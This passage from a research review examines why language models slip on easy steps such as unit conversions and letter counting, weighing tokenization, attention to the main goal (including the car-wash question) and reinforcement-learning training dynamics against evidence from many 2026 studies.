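Splitting numbers into single digits doesn't prevent misalignment errors. In Bie and colleagues' study, models with one token per digit tended to make more of these errors overall than models that group digits. One possible reason is that a 60-digit number is 60 tokens for these models and only 20 for a model with three-digit tokens, so they have more tokens to keep aligned. The result suggests that grouping digits isn't the main problem.

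*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) offers a more direct test with two small Qwen2.5 models, which also read numbers digit by digit. Both the unmodified model and a version trained further on practice sums became less accurate as the numbers grew. An AI agent then wrote an addition procedure directly into the models' weights, the internal numbers that training normally sets. In all ten sessions, the modified model solved every test sum at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent could run it only on sums of up to 12 digits. The procedure can still fail on a long run of columns that each add up to 9. Training hadn't produced a reliable procedure, even though the tokenizer and the size of the network allowed exact addition. Three-digit tokens may still make such a procedure harder to learn.

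Giving a model a calculator gets around most of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Bie and colleagues' test when it could run code, usually a short Python script. The remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying its result. To copy a long result, the model has to read and write it as tokens, so tokenization might contribute to the copying errors, but it can't explain why a model doesn't use a working calculator.

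Long additions are also a poor stand-in for the easy steps in most composite tasks. Most people wouldn't call adding two 60-digit numbers easy, and they would probably make errors too. Converting minutes to seconds means multiplying a short number by 60, without aligning dozens of digits.

### Writing numbers as well as reading them

Token size also determines how much of an answer a model has to work out at once. A model with three-digit tokens has to work out all three digits of 578 before writing any of them, while a model with one-digit tokens can write the 5 first and then work out the rest. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that this changes the task a model learns, because training scores one output token at a time. If the right answer is 578 and a model with three-digit tokens predicts 579, it gets no credit for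 the two correct digits.

Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on three-digit addition, using either single digits or whole numbers as tokens and varying this choice independently for the question and the answer. No commercial model allows this comparison, because the same tokenizer handles both. The networks also read and wrote the digits in reverse order, so that carries moved in the same direction as the writing. Across repeated training runs, networks with the same kind of answer tokens learned in similar ways, whatever tokens they used for the question. The researchers conclude that the answer's tokenization drives performance.

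Their accuracy figures for the best-trained networks are less clear-cut. Networks with single digits on both sides got 100% of test sums right, the two mixed designs got 98.9% and 98.6%, and networks with whole numbers on both sides got 85.3%. At least among the best networks, single digits on either side gave most of the benefit.

The internal measurements fit their argument better. They trained simple classifiers to read the answer's digits from a network's internal activity just before it wrote the answer. In networks that wrote whole numbers at once, the classifiers could read all three digits by the last layer. In networks that wrote one digit at a time, the classifiers could read only the first digit and stayed near chance on the others.

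This makes carries difficult when a model writes a sum in the usual order, because it has to write the first digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in the usual order, the networks that wrote single digits contained some information about later digits, though often only a little. This may help explain why models with one-digit tokens still make carry errors. But the experiment covers only three-digit sums and tiny networks, without reinforcement learning or written reasoning.

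The choice of tokens also complicates comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without accounting for this.

### Counting letters

The argument about letters is much the same. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives three identification numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's. To count the r's by adding the one in "raw" to the two in "berry", the model has to have learned the spelling of each token during training.

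The best evidence that tokens matter here comes from models that read bytes instead. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on roughly the same text, one reading ordinary tokens and the other reading single bytes, which for English text means single characters. On a test of manipulating letters and words, the largest byte model scored 99.9% and its token counterpart scored 80.8%. The byte models also do more computation on the same text, which may account for some of the difference.

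Training can make up for much of this disadvantage. *Bolmo* (2025) converted an existing model to bytes and trained it on a mix that included a small amount of letter exercises. The byte model scored 78.6 on the same kind of test, up from the original model's 56.9. Training the original model on the same mix with its old tokenizer raised its score to 72.9, about three quarters of that improvement.

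Models with ordinary tokens also have some information about letters. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), one such model spelled words correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a byte model. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that had to say, without any written reasoning, how often a letter occurs in a word. The models' answers were not much better than chance. But a simple classifier could read the correct count from most of their layers with more than 80% accuracy, even when the model's answer was wrong. The last layers then favoured a default answer, such as 1.

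Fu and colleagues' results also support this. GPT-4o miscounted the letters in 17% of 10,000 words, and its errors correlated much more strongly with repeated letters (0.50) than with the number of tokens (0.19). The model usually recognised which letters were there but failed to count them. Access to the spelling doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), adding spelling information to each token improved letter counting by 14.8 percentage points, but the model still couldn't reverse a single word.

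### Edits that change nothing

Tokenization may also affect simple editing, because the same word can often be written with different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" can be one token or three ("un", "bel", "ievable"), and many words have one token with a leading space and another without. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5% of the main words in news articles and asked open models with up to 30 billion parameters to replace them. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes produced different tokens that spelled the same word. The researchers call these "phantom edits" and argue that the model treats the change of tokens as a real replacement.

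When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens involved, phantom edits fell to about 0–5% of trials, and the models made more real replacements. This is weaker support than it seems, because a model that had ignored the instruction and copied the word would also have to write something else once the tokens for copying were blocked. The brackets might also explain some cases, since a word directly after a bracket lacks the space that precedes it in running text. In one model, about 72% of phantom edits swapped one single token for another, as would happen if the two tokens were the same word with and without a space. The study didn't test arithmetic.

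### Results for models from 2026

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, count the characters in English words. Accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning turned on, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so these results don't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

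Their comparison with random strings of the same length is better evidence. Tokenizers cut these strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English words. If tokens hide letters, random strings should be easier even though they are unfamiliar. Across five letter-level tasks and one on longer text, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. The other 172 showed no significant difference, often because the models got nearly everything right on both.

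*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash, when counting long lists, often gave a count exactly 100 too low. This error has little to do with number tokens. If they were responsible, changing how the model wrote its answer should have helped, but the count was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary digits, 31 of 62 with number words and 42 of 58 with spaces between the digits. GPT-5.4 never made this error, though it was tested on shorter lists.

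Ni tested several 2026 models on a broad set of number tasks, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and picking out digits. On numbers of ordinary length, GPT-5.4 scored 76.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 82.2% and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning 92.5%. On longer numbers, their scores fell to 40.2%, 50.0% and 63.4%. More reasoning raised Gemini 3's score on the longer numbers to 85.0% with the same tokenizer, but used about 21 times as many tokens. These scores need some caution, because Ni also reports that Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning solved only 26.4% of a set of grade-school word problems, which is implausibly low and may reflect a problem with the test.

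### Which slips fit this explanation

A tokenizer normally splits a number the same way in a long engineering problem as in a one-line question. If the splitting alone caused an error, the model should make that error on the one-line question too. Tokenization alone therefore does not easily explain errors on steps that the model reliably gets right in isolation. It can still make errors more likely in a hard task, because the harder steps may produce long, awkward numbers that the model then has to copy, compare or add.

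The errors most likely to come from tokenization are therefore a digit lost in copying a long number, a misaligned sum, a wrong comparison of two decimals, or a missed requirement about characters, such as a limit on the length of a file name. Tokenization might also explain some of the powers-of-ten errors in the small model mentioned earlier. It may contribute to the faulty arithmetic that Gull and colleagues flagged, but extra reasoning removed many of those errors without changing the tokenizer.

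Tokenization doesn't explain the missing 60 in the pipe problem. The model left out the division by 60 rather than misreading a number or dividing incorrectly, and it would have done so however the tokenizer split the digits. A different tokenizer also wouldn't have helped the agent in EngiWorld that entered a load as a pressure, because the instruction it missed was written in ordinary words.

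## The attention explanation: models follow the main goal and overlook small requirements

The missing 60 looks more like an oversight. On this view, the model can do the easy step but focuses on the main goal and misses the small requirement. The engineer asks for a pressure loss, most of the work concerns turbulence and friction, and little in the question draws attention to the word "minute".

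"Attention" is meant loosely here, so the explanation is about the model's behaviour, not the network's attention layers. If the explanation is right, a model should miss the requirement more often when the rest of the request is more prominent, and it should get the step right when someone points to it. Most of the experiments so far use everyday questions, and many are based on a single question about a car wash.

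### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking. That answer is wrong because, as in the repair shop puzzle, the car has to get there too.

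Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. On a single try, 42 wrongly chose walking. Over ten tries each, only five models were right every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), and 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The wrong answers focused on the short distance, the fuel and the environment. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose driving, so the question is harder than it looks, at least for people answering quickly.

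Some of the correct answers were also suspicious. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first try because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten tries it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. One category had five questions like the car wash, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. The models averaged 40.0% on these questions, tied for the lowest of any category, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 73% and GPT-4o at 0%. Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score here by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. These changes are weak evidence because they probably amount to two answers and one answer, respectively. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the total of 300 answers per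 model implies three, or 15 answers per category.

Newer models do better on the original question, but this is weak evidence because the question is now famous and may be in their training data. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in a single run.

### How much the car counts

The most careful study of the question is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*. They started with seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Instead of collecting written answers, they measured how strongly each model leaned towards one word or the other:

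$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model prefers walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. Walking to the coffee shop makes sense only when it is near. Driving to the car wash is right at every distance, so if the hidden constraint determined the answer, the score would stay negative and hardly change with distance.

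None of the models showed such a flat line. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance much as their scores for coffee did (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but started lower. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. Even at +4.9, "walk" is more than 100 times as probable as "drive". The model first preferred driving at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for coffee. So the need for the car did influence the answer, roughly as if the car wash were further away, but a short distance outweighed it.

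Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six, but its score fell with distance, as the other models' scores did. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to make its answer correct.

These results suggest a milder version of the attention explanation, in which the models consider the requirement but give it too little weight. The measurement is limited, though, because Li and colleagues took the probabilities before the models could write any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B passed their test but was right only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's, which asked for reasoning along with the answer. The models also don't always underweight the requirement. When the question was how to get a heavy purchase home, or whether to use a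 cheaper shop that didn't offer the service, most of the models Li and colleagues tested chose correctly at every distance or price.

### Which hidden constraints models miss

To find out how common such errors are, Li and colleagues built HOB, a test of 500 prompts that combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. Each of 14 models answered every prompt ten times. When the constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. For presence constraints, where an object has to be at the destination, the average was 61.5%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 60%.

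Models made more errors when the cue was stronger. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue (the car wash is 50 metres from the front door), 76.1% with a medium one (a ten-minute walk) and 84.3% with a weak one (two miles). The attention explanation predicts this, but a model that gave the car no weight would show the same pattern, since driving is the usual choice for two miles anyway.

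That problem affects every test in which the constraint always applies. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is the safe answer to such questions. Testing a version of the question without the constraint helps separate the two explanations. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine, and a model that still recommends driving probably wasn't reasoning about the car in the original question.

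Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, which has 100 pairs of nearly identical scenarios. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer and the change reversed it. Ten models then answered each version seven times in July 2026. The score is called selectivity:

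$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses the same action after the constraint is removed. A model that always drives has $p_A = p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is 0, as is that of a model that always walks. Only a model that drives when the car is needed and walks when it isn't can reach 1.

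| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity $S$ | $p_A$ for presence constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

All ten models acted on an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually gave the same answer after the constraint was removed. Some apparently correct answers are therefore failures too, because the model would give them even without the constraint that makes them correct. The human scores are somewhat inflated, since the scenarios were chosen using the same ratings.

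Walking to the car wash is the worse error in practice because it defeats the purpose of the trip, while driving 50 metres for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. But a cautious default makes models look better at accounting for small requirements than they are, and Wunderlich's and Tang's tests can't detect this default.

Models also miss some kinds of constraint far more than others:

| Kind of constraint | Example | HOB accuracy when it applies | CORE-100 $p_A$ | CORE-100 $p_R$ |
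|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% | 0.995 | 0.22 |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 0.996 | 0.21 |
| Procedural | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 0.997 | 0.28 |

In CORE-100, the models almost never missed a validity, scope or procedural constraint. The car-wash question tests the one kind of hidden constraint that models often miss, so it is a poor guide to hidden constraints in general. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors even on that kind.

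### Pointing out the requirement

If models miss a constraint because something else is more prominent, stating the constraint should help. Li and colleagues added one clause to each scenario, either stating the constraint (the couch is too heavy to carry) or giving an irrelevant detail of the same length (the couch has a gray cover). Compared with the irrelevant detail, stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 7 for GPT-5.4. So these models could often use the constraint once it was stated, which supports calling the original errors slips.

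General reminders worked much less well. Li and colleagues asked four models to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, by 4 points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised the share of HOB prompts it got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100 the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 4 points, because it mostly made the model apply constraints that weren't there.

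Graders can make the same error. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge answers to versions of scenarios where the original constraint no longer applied. When they told it which constraint the scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When they gave it only the question and the correct answer, it graded all of them correctly.

Models sometimes state the problem and go ahead anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are physically impossible or can't achieve their purpose, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. The requests included numbers that invite a calculation, and models did worse when there were more of them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining to work out a plan in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 recognised the problem and complied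 anyway in 21.7% of cases, and GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0%, so the models hadn't overlooked the problem in those cases.

Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked them again, either revealing the problem or asking about the fact without the task. More than 90% of the new answers were right. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but the task suppressed it. However, they only asked again in cases where the model had already recognised the problem, which makes the high score less surprising. They also selected requests that had made a model fail, so their percentages don't estimate how often models fail this way in everyday use.

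### The same instruction in a short and a long prompt

Jo tested which prompts lead Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the car-wash question correctly. Given only the question, the model was wrong in all 20 trials. With an assigned role and facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it was right in 6 of 20. With the same role and an instruction to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it was right in 17 of 20. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash, or something similar, in all 17 correct trials, and as getting the person there in the 3 failures.

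So having the relevant facts in the prompt helped less than stating the goal before answering. The model also corrected 95% of its wrong answers to the bare question when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, although that follow-up question nearly reveals the answer.

The second study, Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the four-step instruction in a real product. Jo's InterviewMate coaches people in job interviews, and its prompt had grown to more than 60 lines about style, length and the use of exact numbers. With the original ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. With the same four steps inside the long prompt, it was right in 0 of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

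Jo attributes the failure to the model giving its answer before its reasoning. The long prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, which encouraged this order. Because a model writes from left to right, reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. In a separate manual test, the model first answered "Walk", then went through the four steps, wrote that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

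The samples are small. Six successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 54%, though the gap to 100 out of 100 is much too large to be chance. The bigger problem is that the two prompts differ in many ways. The long one also told the model to play a job candidate and to answer most questions in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for reasoning. Jo didn't remove the suspect instructions one at a time or try prompts of intermediate length, so we can't separate the effect of answering first from that of having many instructions. Both studies cover one question and one family of models. Neither includes a version without the constraint, so part of the improvement could be a stronger preference for driving, although the model's description of the task in the first study suggests otherwise.

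### Serious findings outside the task

In one experiment, people counting basketball passes in a video often failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) looks for something similar in AI models, using written descriptions of chest scans.

In June 2026, Shin gave four models 64 scenarios with different instructions. Each scenario described a nodule (a small spot on the lung) and an unrelated, serious finding, such as a life-threatening form of collapsed lung. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the serious one practically every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the serious finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When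 told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, none of the models mentioned the serious finding.

Shin argues that instructions cause the narrow focus in both people and models. In reply to the objection that the models were only following instructions, Shin notes that the people in the gorilla experiment were too, since they missed the gorilla because someone had told them to count passes.

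This doesn't fully answer the objection. People who miss the gorilla are usually surprised to learn it was there, whereas a model that leaves out a collapsed lung may have treated it as outside the request. When the model was told to mention nothing else, the objection seems right, and those results provide little evidence about whether models overlook findings. A request for a detailed work-up of the nodule doesn't forbid other findings, so the omissions there are more worrying, but the reports alone can't show whether the model overlooked the finding or detected it and left it out.

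One of Shin's results supports the second reading. On 24 of the scenarios, Shin asked between one and three specific questions about the nodule. If the task used up a limited capacity, more questions should have led to more omissions. With one question, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the serious finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of scenarios. The two OpenAI models never mentioned it, so longer answers didn't help every model.

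Shin then added a second model as a critic. GPT-4o mini wrote nodule reports for 24 scenarios and left out the serious finding in all of them. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and told it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It caught all 24. In 24 other scenarios with no such finding, it raised three false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had itself left out about half of these findings when asked for a work-up of the nodule, so its performance depended more on the instruction than on its ability.

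GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were old models by June 2026, and newer ones varied. On the 24 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the serious finding in 83% to 96% of its nodule reports, even when told to report only on the nodule. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9%. GPT-5 never did, but only nine of its answers to the work-up request were usable. The study has some limitations. Shin is its only author. AI judges scored the answers, and in the main experiment they read only the first 1,500 characters. In a later run with full answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mentioned the finding in about 20% of scenarios, up from 8% or 9%. The 64 scenarios combine eight nodules with eight findings, so they aren't 64 independent cases.

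### From hidden requirements to required steps

These results apply only partly to a unit conversion inside a derivation. A model can give the complete work-up of the nodule that the user asked for without mentioning the collapsed lung, but it can't get the pressure loss in the pipe right without dividing by 60. The pipe question also states that the flow is in litres per minute, whereas nobody told the chatbots that the car had to come along. Following the main goal should lead the model to the conversion, because it has to calculate the speed for the friction formula, and that requires the flow rate in the right units.

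*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) is closer to this case because it tested stated requirements. It compared Qwen3 and Hunyuan models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning helped them meet requirements that involve planning the whole answer, but made them worse at exact local requirements, which a single stray token can break. Longer answers explained much, but not all, of the decline. In some failures, the model had discussed the relevant rule in its reasoning, so the attention explanation doesn't cover them.

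Extra requirements can also harm the main task, so models don't always put the main goal first. In *SciMIF* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B generally answered scientific questions less accurately when they came with additional instructions.

The errors in engineering problems also look less regular than the attention explanation predicts. Gull and colleagues found that strong models usually solved most versions of a problem and failed a few, although the goal was the same in all of them. If a prominent goal reliably made models overlook a conversion, a model should miss it in nearly every version, much as 33 models failed the car-wash question ten times out of ten. A prominent goal might still make a slip more likely each time. Testing models on the same conversion alone and inside a derivation could show whether it does.

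The attention explanation works best for steps that a model skipped, such as the division by 60, and for stated details that an agent didn't follow, such as the column name and load type in EngiWorld. It works poorly for the faulty arithmetic that Gull and colleagues flagged, because there the model attempted the step but got a wrong result.

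## The training explanation: what models practise and what they are rewarded for

Training might explain why a strong model writes out a simple calculation and gets the wrong result, which neither tokenization nor a prominent main goal easily explains. This explanation combines three claims that each need their own evidence: the text that models learn from may favour common forms and leave out trivial steps, reinforcement learning may give little weight to problems a model already solves, and a reward for the final answer may not penalise a wrong step when the answer is right.

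### What the training text contains

A model that learns by predicting internet text gets the most practice on whatever appears there most often. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that this would affect accuracy even on tasks with a single correct answer, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations are about equally hard, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common in text, while the second has no particular use.

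Accuracy also depends on how probable the answer is. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In one counting example, it answered correctly when there were 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 29 occurs much less often in text than 30.

GPT-4 is out of date, but the effect also appeared in o1, the first model OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely ones, though o1 often did better than earlier models. If current models still have this weakness, they should sometimes replace unfamiliar values with familiar ones. For example,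 a model might use the usual 9.81 m/s² for gravity when the problem says 9.79. This weakness wouldn't explain the missing 60, because litres per minute is a common unit.

Gaps in training data can make a model fail at a trivial task, as an experiment with a much smaller model shows. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each one with an algorithm, and trained a network of the same general design as ChatGPT to predict the solutions move by move. The network failed on only two of 3,000 random test boards.

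Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution. The network made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. The network gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. But every solution in the training data ends with a move from a nearly solved board, so the network had practised the last move many times, always after a long series of other moves. It could do the easy step as part of the hard task but not on its own, which is the opposite of what happens when a model drops the 60.

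Training text could produce the pattern in the pipe example only if it showed a step often in simple exercises and rarely inside hard problems. That may well be true of unit conversions. A school exercise shows the division by 1,000 and then by 60, while an engineering paper is more likely to give the flow as 0.0005 cubic metres per second and go straight to the friction formula. A model that learned from such papers might also leave out the written division, and would then have to get the conversion right in one step.

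Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture. McCoy and colleagues list eleven effects of learning from text, and omitted steps aren't among them. Researchers could test the conjecture by training two small models on the same worked solutions, one with the trivial steps written out and one without, and comparing how often each model makes mistakes.

### Why a mastered problem teaches the model nothing

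The claim about reinforcement learning follows from the way a common training method works. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for RLVR, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. In the simplest version, a program gives each attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates the attempt's advantage:

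$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether its step was correct or wrong.

If a share $p$ of the attempts is right, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

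$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For a group of 16 attempts, the advantages are:

| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | |

When all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. (The standard deviation is also zero, but the software avoids dividing by it.)

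RLVR can correct slips on easy steps, and GRPO does so strongly when a slip shows up in a group of attempts. Suppose the model solves the pipe problem in 15 of 16 attempts and drops the 60 in the other. The failed attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, almost four times the penalty for a wrong attempt when half the group is right.

The trouble is that rare slips seldom show up. If a model drops the 60 in 1% of its attempts and otherwise solves the problem, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one slip is

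$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

If the model slips once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 1.6%. As slips become rarer, training can correct them less often, so a low rate of slips could persist through a lot of training.

### Filtering out easy problems

Generating attempts takes a lot of computing power, so developers often remove problems that are unlikely to teach the model anything. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had a weak model try each problem 16 times and dropped any problem it solved at least 15 times. Together with rules against faulty and unsuitable problems, this cut their maths collection from about 118,000 problems to 54,000. Such a filter could remove a problem on which the model slips once in 16 attempts, which is the case with the strong correction in the table.

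Other filters are stricter. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiads, initially removed problems as "trivial" if the model solved them more than 70% of the time, then lowered that threshold later in training. In *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026), a filter for programming problems removed 30% of the data, including more than 65% of the easy problems. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) kept only the hardest 5,399 of about 103,000 maths problems. This shifted the mix towards subjects such as topology and abstract algebra and away from standard calculus, so the model probably got less practice with ordinary calculations.

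Developers can also filter during training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates extra attempts and discards groups whose rewards are all the same. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) instead selects questions by success rate before training and filters those again as the model improves.

However, these filters leave in the easy steps within hard problems. A hard problem about flow in a pipe still requires the model to convert litres per minute, and the model gets no reward if it does this wrong. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the key steps of hard problems as hints and withdrew the hints as training went on. They assumed that models could handle routine steps without help. While a model has the hints, its reward depends even more on getting the routine steps right.

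The choice of problems may also matter less than the strict filters suggest. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that difficulty labels were unstable. Of 1,023 training problems, the filter flagged 404 in at least one of five training runs but only 218 in all five. Changing which problems the filter removed didn't necessarily change overall accuracy much. Most of the 218 were problems the model never solved, so the study is better evidence about filtering out hard problems than easy ones.

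### Do models forget easy problems?

A model could get worse at easy problems if it stopped practising them, because training on other problems changes the same weights. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, looked for this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model that handles text and images. They counted a problem as mastered when every attempt in a group was right, and later gave the model some of these problems again. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), the new attempts were a mix of right and wrong. This is the pattern expected of a slip, where the model can solve a problem but doesn't do so every time.

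Chance alone could produce a figure like 21%, though, so it isn't proof of forgetting. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem stays at 97% throughout training. In a group of eight attempts, the usual size in this study, it has a 78% chance of getting all eight right, and the problem then counts as mastered. In the next group, it has a 22% chance of making at least one error.

Qin and colleagues' better evidence comes from an experiment in which a model reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 training steps. The longer the delay, the further the model fell behind the version with immediate review. Regular reviews, which made up about 2% of the training problems, also raised the average score on eight tests to 64.1, compared with 60.3 for GRPO alone.

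Even the "mastered" problems were difficult, since Qin and colleagues trained the model only on problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them and trained separate copies of the model on each level of difficulty. When they trained a copy only on hard problems and extended the training from 512 to 2,048 steps, it gradually became worse at easy problems but learned to solve more of the problems that the original model had never solved.

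When Nguyen and colleagues instead mixed easy and hard problems, the model improved mainly on the easy ones and made little progress on the hard ones. This counts against the idea that RLVR generally neglects easy problems. The model still learns something from a problem it usually solves, as long as some of its attempts fail.

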